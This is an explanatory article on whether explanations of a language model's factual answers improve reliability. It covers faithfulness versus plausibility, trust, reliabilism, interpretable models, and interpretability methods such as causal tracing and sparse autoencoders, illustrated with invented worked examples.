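# Does explaining a language model's factual reasoning make its answers more reliable?

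## What is being explained, and what counts as more reliable?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. People use these models to look up facts and check claims, but the models' wrong answers read as fluently as their right ones. Explainability research tries to show how a model arrives at its output, partly for practical reasons. Sun (2026) points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that people who use a model for something like fact-checking want to know how it derived an answer so that they can decide whether to rely on it. Whether explanations help with that decision depends on what counts as an explanation and what "reliable" means.

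Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Canberra". At least three things could be called an explanation of that answer.

The most familiar kind of explanation is the reasons a model writes for its answer. A model that names Canberra as Australia's capital might add that Sydney and Melbourne both wanted to be the capital, and that the country built a new city as a compromise. When a model writes its reasoning before the answer, researchers call that text a chain of thought.

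A researcher with access to the model's internals could interpret its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. One common tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations to predict some property, such as whether a statement is true. The probe might give "The capital of Australia is Canberra" a high score.

A causal account is more ambitious because it describes the steps inside the model that led from the question to the word "Canberra". Researchers can test its predictions by causal intervention, which means changing an activation or a weight (a number fixed during training) and checking whether the output changes as predicted. If a particular component supplies the capital, as the account holds, then disabling it should disrupt the model's answer about the capital but leave its answer about Australia's currency unchanged.

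### Inside the model

A model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It assigns each token a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers at each token position. For a ten-token question, that model computes about 1.3 million numbers, even counting only the lists after each layer.

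Each layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between positions, so the list at the end of the question can take in information from both "capital" and "Australia". Its multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer works on each position separately. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) attributes most feature extraction to the MLP layers. Features are directions or units in the activations that respond to a recognisable concept.

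Both parts add their results to what is already there. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the update as

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

where h(i, l) is the list for token i after layer l, a(i, l) is what the attention heads contribute and f(i, l) is what the MLP layer contributes. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes it as a communication channel that all the components share. The addition is convenient for anyone who wants to experiment. Since every contribution is a separate term in a sum, a researcher can remove or replace one term and let the rest of the model run on.

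After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks the next token from those probabilities. Attention gives each position information only from itself and earlier positions, so only the final position has access to the whole question. Researchers studying how a model reached an answer often start there.

This design has no dedicated step for checking whether "Canberra" is true. If the model had written "Sydney", it would have used the same procedure. "Hallucination" usually means a fluent statement that is false or unsupported, but *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) proposes limiting the word to confident errors, so that a suitably hedged wrong guess would not count.

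*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) stresses that probing is correlational. If a probe can recover the truth of a statement from a model's activations, they contain information about its truth, but the model may not have used that information when it answered. Finding out whether it did requires an intervention.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities of explanations that are easily confused. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes the process that produced the answer, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing.

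The story about Sydney and Melbourne is plausible and historically correct, but it may misdescribe the model, which may have produced "Canberra" only because that word so often follows "the capital of Australia" in its training text. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) makes the general point that a model can reach the right conclusion by a different route from the one a sound explanation describes. An explanation can also be plausible when the answer is wrong, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes. If a model answers "Sydney" and cites the city's size and fame, a reader who does not know the capital may well be satisfied.

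Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, imagine a case with higher stakes. A model predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy and writes that it relied on the white blood cell count and serotonin levels. The physician finds this medically sensible and accepts the prediction, which was actually based on the number of days since the patient's last visit or the weekday of the appointment. The explanation is unfaithful, but the physician doesn't look further because it is plausible.

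An explanation can also be faithful but unhelpful. Agarwal and colleagues imagine a student who asks for the value of 5!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 5. If the model has memorised 120, a faithful explanation would be that it recalled the answer, which would teach the student nothing. Writing out 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 would teach the student something, whether or not the model multiplied anything. A causal account of "Canberra" in terms of layer numbers and attention heads could likewise be accurate but mean little to most readers.

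Faithfulness also depends on whether the model writes its reasons before or after its answer. Reasons written after an answer cannot have produced it. In a chain of thought, the reasons come first. In Sun's notation, the model generates reasoning r from the question x with probability p(r | x), and then an answer y with probability p(y | x, r). The reasoning is therefore part of the input to the answer and can change it, but may not. If the question alone already makes "Canberra" almost certain, the reasoning, however sensible, only justifies an answer the model would almost certainly have given anyway.

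Faithfulness is also much harder to check than plausibility. Asking readers to judge it does not work because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. Sun adds that nobody can observe a model's reasoning process directly, so every test of faithfulness relies on a proxy with its own assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies, so it will be wrong about the model somewhere, but in practice it only needs to be faithful enough for its intended use.

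### Three meanings of "more reliable"

In the simplest sense, a model becomes more reliable when it makes fewer errors. Answer accuracy is the share of its answers that are correct, and the developer can improve it by changing the training data, the weights or the way the model runs. A model can also decline to answer, which complicates this measure. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and its developer then makes it decline 20 of them, including 15 it would have got wrong. It now gives 80 answers, 55 of them correct, so its answer accuracy rises from 60% to about 69% even though it answers five fewer questions correctly. Yona and colleagues recommend reporting both figures, because a model that declines every question makes no errors but is useless.

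A user cannot change the model but can choose which answers to accept, and an explanation might improve those choices even if the model keeps making the same mistakes. The relevant measure is discrimination, which is how much more often users accept right answers than wrong ones. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish it from trust, which is an attitude, and from reliance, which is the behaviour of following advice. Under the definition they adopt, reliance is appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Accepting a wrong answer is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance.

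Auditors judge a model as a whole, for example whether its developer trained it to hide something or whether it depends on information it should ignore. Audit accuracy is the share of these verdicts that are correct. If an auditor examines 20 models, 10 of them with a planted fault, and classifies 16 correctly, audit accuracy is 80%. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that different audiences need different things from interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Policymakers and auditors need summaries of a whole system, whereas end users need a rationale in everyday terms. An explanation that suits one of these groups may be useless to the other. A correct verdict also doesn't improve the model's answers until someone acts on it.

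### An invented example with 100 answers

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Readers who don't know which answers are right accept or reject each one. With no explanation, they accept 60% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. Explanation A raises both rates to 80%. Explanation B raises acceptance of right answers to 80% and lowers acceptance of wrong answers to 40%.

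| | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 60) | 36 | 48 | 48 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 40) | 24 | 32 | 16 |
| Wrong share of accepted answers | 40% | 40% | 25% |
| Correct judgments (of 100) | 52 | 56 | 72 |

A correct judgment means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. The model's own accuracy is 60% in every column because neither explanation changes the model.

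Explanation A raises trust without improving discrimination. Readers accept more right and wrong answers alike, and the answers they accept are as likely to be wrong as before. The number of correct judgments still rises from 52 to 56, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that the explanation works. It rises only because the model is right more often than not, so readers accept 12 more right answers and 8 more wrong ones. If they accepted every answer without reading it, they would score 60. Had the model been right on only 40 questions, the same shift in acceptance would have lowered their score from 48 to 44. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) states the general rule that accepting more advice from an AI system helps people when the system is more accurate than they are, and can hurt when they are more accurate than the system.

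How often people follow a model is, by itself, a poor guide to how accurate their final decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that if a system is right two thirds of the time and people follow it two thirds of the time, their final accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which recommendations they follow.

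Signal detection theory, a framework for describing how people tell a signal from noise, gives a compact way to keep the two effects apart. Let H be the share of right answers that readers accept and F the share of wrong answers that they accept. The function Z converts a share into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the two standard measures:

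d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Sensitivity (d′) rises as readers get better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The criterion (c) measures how readily they accept answers, with lower values meaning they accept more readily. With no explanation, d′ is 0 and c is −0.25. Explanation A leaves d′ at 0 and lowers c to −0.84. Explanation B raises d′ to about 1.1 and barely changes c, to −0.29. Sensitivity and criterion also need to be separated when assessing auditors, because an auditor who declares every model faulty will catch every faulty one. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Accuracy* that an overseer who rejects more may simply be more suspicious.

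We can't tell from these figures whether explanation B is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights the words a model supposedly relied on. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Readers find highlighted content words more convincing, so they accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, even though every highlight misstates what the model relied on. An explanation that helps users is therefore not necessarily faithful.

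### Scores for detectors: AUROC and calibration

Readers in the example could only accept or reject an answer, but a probe or a model that states its confidence gives each answer a numerical score. Researchers judge these scores in two ways.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores rank the answers. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Suppose right answers are the positive cases, and two right answers score 0.9 and 0.6 while two wrong answers score 0.7 and 0.2. The right answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

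Calibration is how closely a model's confidence scores match how often its answers are correct. If a well-calibrated model gives 50 answers a confidence of 0.8 each, about 40 of them should be correct.

Confidence scores can be well calibrated without ranking true answers above false ones. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. Its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5 because true and false answers get the same score. Conversely, a detector that gives every right answer 0.55 and every wrong answer 0.50 has an AUROC of 1 but is poorly calibrated, since all of the answers at 0.55 are correct and none of those at 0.50 are. A developer who knew this could filter out every error with a cut-off between the two values, but a user who saw only the number 0.50 next to an answer would think it had a 50% chance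 of being right.

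## Is knowing how an answer was reached a reason to trust it?

Suppose someone asks a language model where Aiko Tanaka, an invented chess player, was born, and it answers "Japan". The answer is right, but the model has no information about Tanaka. It has linked a Japanese surname to Japan, and it would give the same answer for a Tanaka born in São Paulo, which has a large population of Japanese descent.

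A user who accepts this answer ends up with a true belief, but philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what would give the user a good reason to accept it. Some would base trust on how the model reached the answer, and others on how often the model is right.

### Warranted and unwarranted trust

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) describe trust as accepting a risk. A user trusts a model to do something specific, such as name birthplaces correctly, and stands to lose if it fails. Jacovi and colleagues call this expected behavior a contract, and a model is trustworthy if it can keep that contract. Trust is warranted only when the model's trustworthiness causes it.

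Jacovi and colleagues give an example of unwarranted trust in which a user trusts a model because its interface is polished. Good interfaces and good models often go together, because a well-funded developer can pay for both. But if someone secretly made the model worse and left the interface alone, this user would trust it just as much. The researchers therefore propose measuring how much people trust a model, making the model better or worse, then measuring their trust again. The more their trust changes, the more of it was warranted.

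The same test works for explanations. A developer could replace a model that recalls birthplaces with one that invents them but writes equally fluent reasons. If readers trust both models equally, their trust came from the fluency. Unwarranted trust does not always cause harm. Someone who believes the answer about Tanaka because it sounded authoritative is right, but would have believed a false answer too. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) allows for such cases. It expects warranted trust to be mostly appropriate but does not expect all appropriate trust to be warranted.

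A patient might trust a doctor for citing respectable studies or for having a long history of correct diagnoses. Jacovi and colleagues call the first kind of trust, based on visible reasoning, intrinsic, and the second, based on observed behaviour, extrinsic. They think either can be warranted. Intrinsic trust requires that the user correctly understand the model's true reasoning, and that this reasoning match what the user already regards as a sound way to do the task. A person with no idea how the task should be done therefore cannot gain intrinsic trust, however simple the model. Most people do have an idea of how to find out where someone was born, and it doesn't include guessing from the surname.

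People may not need intrinsic trust, which is based on how a model reasons, when they can have extrinsic trust, which is based on how well it performs. Lipton (2016) observes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that if trust only means confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability serves no purpose. Any argument for showing a model's reasoning therefore has to identify something that accuracy figures don't measure.

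### Right answers for bad reasons

The surname case suggests one candidate:

1. A model can give right answers by a method that works only while some coincidence holds.
2. When the coincidence ends, the model starts making errors.
3. Someone who can see the method can spot the coincidence before it ends.
4. So seeing the method provides evidence about future answers that past answers do not.

Medicine has real examples of the first two premises. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes researchers who noticed that their neural network for reading X-rays was picking up on the word "portable" in the image, which identified the type of X-ray machine rather than anything about the patient's anatomy. The network's accuracy could have dropped if a hospital bought new equipment, even if its patients stayed the same.

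Lipton discusses a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. These patients did die less often, because doctors treated them more aggressively. But if a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, it would have treated them less aggressively, and the prediction would have stopped being true. No test on the existing patient records could have revealed this problem, because the prediction was correct for those records.

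The argument depends mostly on the third premise. To see what was wrong with the pneumonia model, a reader had to know both that it lowered the risk for asthma and, from a source other than the model, how hospitals treat asthmatic patients. A reader without that medical knowledge might have mistaken the lower risk for a discovery. The explanation also has to be faithful. If the model that guessed from Tanaka's surname wrote that she grew up in Osaka, a reader would not see the coincidence. Researchers could test the third premise by showing people explanations of several models, asking them which models will fail on new cases, and comparing their predictions with ones based on test scores alone.

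### Cases that no test covers

A second argument is that seeing how a model reasons can justify trust in cases that testing can't cover. Test results support trust only in cases similar to the tests, but people want to use models in some situations that no test set represents, or that would require an impractical number of tests. If someone can inspect a model's method and judge it sound, that judgment can extend to those situations.

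The arithmetic of rare errors partly supports the argument. A model with a true error rate of p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing n independent tests without a mistake. Setting that chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so 1,000 error-free tests are still compatible with an error rate of 0.3%. At that rate, a service giving a million answers a day would get 3,000 of them wrong. Ruling out error rates above one in 100,000 at the same 5% level would take about 300,000 error-free tests, each with a verified answer.

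Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that understanding models would allow their use in fields where, according to Eleftheros Typos' *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη που δεν καταλαβαίνουμε*, even a few errors could do great damage.

Tests also leave out qualities that are hard to measure. Lipton notes that a hiring algorithm should be productive, ethical and legal, but developers usually can't compute a score for ethics or legality on a test set. He sees the demand for interpretability as a sign that people care about something their measurements omit.

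Whether inspection can fill these gaps depends on how complete it is, because finding one sound step in a model's reasoning does not rule out an unsound one elsewhere. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes a disagreement about how close researchers are to a complete interpretation. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, managed in 2023 to interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now estimates that about 70% of the neurons in a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replies that completeness will be hard to guarantee, because a neuron with a harmless main meaning may do something else in combination with others.

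Even if Cammarata's estimate holds for the whole model, 30% of the neurons have no single main meaning, and a rare failure could depend on any of them. To claim an error rate below one in 100,000, an inspector would need evidence that the inspection misses problems less often than that. So far, the argument supports preferring an inspected model to an uninspected one with the same track record, but not relying on inspection alone.

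### Contesting a decision and repairing a model

A third argument is that people affected by a decision should be able to challenge it, which requires knowing the reasons for it. Someone refused a loan gains little from hearing that the bank's model is 95% accurate, since the refusal may be one of the 5% it gets wrong. To challenge the refusal, they need a claim about their own case that could turn out to be false, and the model's overall accuracy doesn't provide one. According to Lipton, an explanation that lets people challenge a decision must present clear reasoning based on propositions that can be shown to be false, and there must be a way to change the decision when they are.

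Rudin gives an example from American courts, which use a proprietary risk score called COMPAS when deciding on bail and parole. COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs. If each input has a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of forms will have at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). A defendant who can see the inputs and how the score uses them can point out the mistake. A judge who could see the model would also notice that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, which Rudin suspects many judges don't know.

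The same concern now extends to AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes being able to reconstruct what an agent did (auditability) from being able to understand it (legibility). It presents legibility as the foundation for holding anyone accountable after an incident.

Critics sometimes reply that nobody can inspect a human official's brain either. Lipton accepts the comparison, because people justify their decisions afterwards and their stated reasons may have little to do with how they decided. He cites evidence that talk of "leadership" or "originality" in hiring and college admissions often disguises racial or gender discrimination. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that the comparison favours AI, because human reasoning is permanently opaque, whereas researchers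 can examine an AI system's mechanism. If interpretability works, the article argues, it could eventually allow closer review of official decisions than courts can now apply to decisions made by people.

The argument from contestability is weaker for factual answers than for risk scores. A birth certificate could confirm or refute "Tanaka was born in Japan" whether or not the model gave its reasons. Reasons would help if they made such evidence quicker to find, for instance by naming the town or the source. Evidence that people given reasons overturn more wrong decisions without also overturning more right ones would support the argument.

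Repair is a separate matter because it concerns developers, not the people affected. Knowing how a model reaches its answers helps developers improve them, because they can change what causes the errors. For example, if a network relies on the word "portable" on X-rays, they can cover the word and retrain the network. If they know only that the model makes errors, they can add training data but can't be sure it will help.

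Rudin reports that researchers predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid found errors and false assumptions in their data by reading their models. The data included free-text trouble tickets and accounting records going back to the 1890s. Correcting the problems improved performance more than changing the algorithm, which made a difference of at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. Rudin gives no figure for the gains from these corrections, and the models were small enough to read. To show that the argument also applies to language models, developers would have to compare repairs guided by explanations with the same effort spent on ordinary training.

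Repair is also the only one of these arguments that promises higher answer accuracy, since the others leave the model as it is.

### The case for relying on a record

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, though they had good evidence that it did. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London uses examples like this to argue that medicine should require careful proof that an AI system works, as it does for a drug.

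The general position behind this argument is reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even when the believer cannot describe the process. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek apply it to computers in *Grounds for Trust* (2018) under the name computational reliabilism. They argue that people can be justified in believing the results of a computation that nobody can follow in full, provided they have good evidence that the process is reliable. Such evidence includes tests of the software, checks that its results hold up under different assumptions, its history of successes and failures, and the judgment of experts in the field.

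The argument is roughly that people need factual answers to be true, and a process that usually produces true answers gives them good reason to believe the next one. Testing can establish that a process is reliable without revealing how it works, so nobody needs to know how an answer was reached to be justified in trusting it. *Trust in AI* (2022) makes a stronger claim in its subtitle, that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while interacting with a model as a black box is both necessary and sufficient.

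In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) want research on deep neural networks to move towards having experts certify systems by checking their predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, without making claims about what happens inside. They distinguish trust, a psychological confidence that may come from mere familiarity, from reliance, which rests on consistent performance and outputs that people can verify. They base their case partly on the poor quality of existing explanations, citing a review of 34 explanation systems published between 2019 and 2021. The review found that most systems offered shallow explanations, and that the most useful type, in which the system and user adapt to each other, was the least used.

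That is evidence against the explanations people had built by 2021, and better ones might not have the same problem. Lipton raises an objection that would apply even to those. Doctors may find a transparent model easier to accept, but if an opaque one predicts more accurately, choosing the transparent model to win their trust could leave patients worse off. He warns against giving up predictive power merely to satisfy an institution's bias against new methods.

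A good record justifies trust only under certain conditions. According to Jacovi and colleagues, extrinsic trust is trust in the evaluation. The test cases must have correct labels and represent the cases users will bring, the world must not change much after the test, and the measure must capture what users want from the model. The pneumonia model met the first condition, but a hospital that acted on its predictions would have broken the second by changing the conditions the model was tested under.

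Reliabilism also faces what philosophers call the generality problem. How reliable a process is depends on the range of cases considered, and the same process can be assessed over many ranges. Guessing birthplaces from surnames may be very reliable for people in general but useless for the children of emigrants. A user who asks about Aiko Tanaka has to know which level of reliability applies, and can't tell from the record alone.

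Expressing uncertainty in a model's answers could ease the problem. Yona and colleagues argue that people can trust a source with imperfect knowledge if it communicates its uncertainty honestly, as they trust a doctor who distinguishes a diagnosis from a hypothesis. In their proposal, "I am confident" means that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. This would reveal when a model alternates between Japan and Brazil, but not when it consistently relies on the surname, because it would then answer "Japan" every time and "I am confident" would be true. Yona and colleagues call confident errors of this sort honest mistakes and think only more knowledge will remove them.

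### Rudin's alternative: models built to be readable

Rudin objects to building an opaque model and explaining it afterwards, though she is often cited as a critic of explanation in general. She wants developers to build models that people can read from the start. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, present both approaches as ways to make AI intelligible, but Rudin thinks only readable models are safe for high-stakes decisions.

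Her main objection concerns fidelity, or how closely an explanation matches the model it explains. By "explanation" she means a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If it imitated the first perfectly, people could use it instead. But an explanation that matches the original 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and a user who can't tell which 10% has no firm basis for trusting either model.

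An imitation can closely match a model's answers without working the same way. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Because race is correlated with both in the data, an imitation could use race to predict such a model's output, which would wrongly suggest that the model relies on race. Similarly, imagine a model that recalls everyone's country of birth correctly, in a population where 90% of people were born in the country their surname suggests. Guessing from surnames would match 90% of the model's answers, even though the model recalls the birthplaces rather than inferring them from surnames.

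This objection is strong against explanations that only fit a model's outputs, but weaker against causal intervention, which can show that the surname matters to an answer without reproducing the rest of the model. Rudin herself says that even an explanation produced afterwards would have revealed the "portable" problem, so she accepts that an imperfect explanation can sometimes catch a serious fault.

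Her preferred alternative is easiest to see in an example. An algorithm called CORELS produced a complete model for predicting arrest within two years. It predicts an arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County in Florida, this list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, with its 130 or more inputs. CORELS finds such lists by minimising

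(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of an extra rule. With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if that rule removes at least one percentage point of error. Finding the best list is a hard computational problem in general, but CORELS solved this one in under a minute.

Rudin argues from such results that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. She also proposes a milder rule that would require organisations introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the first proposal so that the deployer must show that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. It predicts that organisations would then rarely if ever deploy black boxes for high-stakes decisions.

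The policy depends on interpretable models being as accurate as opaque ones, and Rudin's evidence for this comes mostly from structured data, meaning tables with self-explanatory columns such as age or number of arrests. She grants that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but thinks developers can build some interpretability into those models too. None of her examples is a system that answers open-ended questions in ordinary language. By her reasoning, a readable database of people's birthplaces would be preferable to a language model for questions about birthplaces, but no comparable database covers everything people ask.

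Lipton adds that simple types of model are not automatically readable. A long enough list of rules may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even a short formula can mislead. For example, the association between vaccination and flu may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency.

### Two models and a surname

Suppose a developer has to choose between two models for naming birthplaces and tests both on 1,000 people. One model always goes by the surname, which points to the right country for 900 of them. The other recalls facts about individuals, which it can do for 85% of them, whatever their names. The developer plans to use the chosen model on an archive of emigrant families, where the surname points to the right country for only 300 people in 1,000. All the figures are invented.

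| Correct answers | Surname model | Recall model |
|---|---|---|
| Surname points to the right country (900) | 900 | 765 |
| Surname misleads (100) | 0 | 85 |
| Test accuracy | 90% | 85% |
| Accuracy on the archive | 30% | 85% |

A developer who looks only at test accuracy will choose the surname model, and two thirds or more of the answers about the archive will be wrong. A faithful explanation of both models would have prevented this, but so would separate test results for people with misleading surnames. The surname model gets all 100 of those people wrong, and the developer can find that out without access to its activations. Jacovi and colleagues recommend specialised test sets like this, each designed to check a particular contract.

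An explanation can suggest which shortcut to look for, and a test can then confirm whether that shortcut causes errors. A defender of records can still say that the developer needed a better test and not an explanation, but the developer may not know which test to run. The model might instead have relied on first names, on the language of the question, or on an assumption that chess players come from Russia. Testing each possibility requires dividing the data differently, and the developer may never think of the one that matters. An explanation used to suggest tests doesn't need to be complete or even very reliable, because checking a false lead takes only the time needed to run the test.

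Users see one answer at a time and cannot run tests. Knowing that the model guessed "Japan" from the surname helps a user who has other information, such as a family history that mentions São Paulo, but it helps less if the user has none. Real models may well recall some facts and guess others, and researchers can partly measure which they are doing. A hypothetical model might correctly recall 600 birthplaces and guess another 400 from surnames, getting 320 of the guesses right. A user who rejected every guess would avoid 80 errors but lose 320 of the model's 920 correct answers. That would be a bad trade for someone writing a pub quiz, but a genealogist might accept it.

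Experiments could narrow the disagreement between the two sides. Researchers could plant shortcuts in a set of models and give two teams the same time and money to find them. One team would work only from inputs and outputs, while the other would also use explanations of the models' internals. If the second team found no more shortcuts than the first, the argument from bad reasons would lose most of its practical importance, though its premises might still be true.

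## What can be seen inside a model when it recalls a fact?

If recalling a birthplace and guessing it from a surname produce different activations, a researcher could tell them apart without waiting for a wrong guess. Most research on this question has the model supply one missing word about a named subject. Researchers split such a fact into a subject, a relation and an attribute. In "Beats Music is owned by Apple", these are Beats Music, ownership and Apple.

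The standard account of how a model completes this sentence has three steps. As the model processes the name "Beats Music", its early MLP layers add information about the company to the activations at that position. Information about the relation moves to the last position in the prompt. Attention heads in later layers then pick out the attribute that fits the relation and copy it to the last position, where the model predicts "Apple". Two studies from 2022 and 2023 established most of this account in models small by current standards, and later work has qualified it.

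### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, set out to find which activations matter most when a model recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, damages the model's information about the subject and then repairs one activation at a time. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", it works as follows:

1. Run the model normally, and record every activation and the probability of "Seattle".
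2. Run it again, but add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle" at the input. The probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back the original value of one activation, at one position and one layer. Let the rest of the model continue from there.
4. Measure how much of the lost probability returns, then do the same for every other position and layer.

Two differences summarise the result:

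total effect = P(normal) − P(noisy)

indirect effect = P(repaired) − P(noisy)

Suppose the probability of "Seattle" is 0.80 in the normal run, 0.10 in the noisy run and 0.45 after one repair. The total effect is 0.70 and the indirect effect of that activation is 0.35, so a single repair has undone half the damage. (These numbers are invented.)

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the correct word by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activation at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, almost half. Activations at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had large effects, which was expected because the model's answer is computed there, but the effect at the subject's name was new. Restoring only an MLP layer's contribution at that position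 recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

A further experiment tested whether this repair depended on the MLP layers. The researchers restored an early activation at the subject's name but froze the later MLP contributions there at their noisy values. Restoring an activation in the lowest layers then lost its effect, so an early activation helps only if later MLP layers can process it. Freezing attention in the same way had no comparable effect. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers work like a lookup table that takes in a representation of the subject and outputs remembered properties.

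Causal tracing shows that an activation is enough to restore an answer, but not that the weights at that layer store the fact. Meng and colleagues therefore tested storage separately by editing a single layer's weights so that the model would place the Space Needle in Paris.

### From the subject's name to the answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how information travels between positions. Only attention moves it, so they blocked the last position from attending to chosen earlier positions, over several layers at a time, and measured how much the probability of the answer fell. They tested GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-weight GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly.

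Blocking the subject's name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, and the effect peaked in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject.

Geva and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens to find out what the model had gathered about the subject by then. They took the activation at the end of the subject's name and converted it into word probabilities, as if it had come from the final layer. For "Iron Man", the top-ranked tokens in GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger", "Tony" and "Stark", none of which was in the prompt. They then counted how many of the 50 highest-ranked tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, ignoring common words. The share was close to 50% in the upper layers. It was only 4.1% in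 GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J for the average of the name's input representations, before any layer had changed them. When the researchers switched off the MLP or attention contributions over ten layers at a time, they found that most of the increase came from the early MLP layers.

These tokens are associated with the subject but may not be true of it. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, GPT-2 XL's list contained "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Geva and colleagues found that attention heads in the upper layers usually select the right token, and that the heads' own weights often contain links between subjects and attributes. In the account by Meng and colleagues, by contrast, attention only copies what the middle MLP layers have retrieved. Geva and colleagues observed attention heads extracting the answer in about 70% of the predictions, so this step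 does not explain a sizeable minority of correct answers.

The components most involved in recalling a fact also vary between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed that early MLP layers are important in GPT-type models, but found factual associations more concentrated in attention in models based on Alibaba's Qwen. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the tracing for each new family before relying on a claim about where it stores facts.

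### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

Causal tracing can show that layer 15 matters, but not what the numbers there mean. Individual neurons are a poor guide, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. One suspected reason is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these concepts. It is a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. In the version that Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used in *Do I Know This Entity?*, the calculation is

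a(x) = JumpReLU(x W_enc + b_enc)

SAE(x) = a(x) W_dec + b_dec

where x is the original activation and a(x) is a much longer list that gives the strength of each feature. JumpReLU sets every strength below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The second line rebuilds the activation from the features that remain. Training minimises

‖x − SAE(x)‖² + λ‖a(x)‖₀

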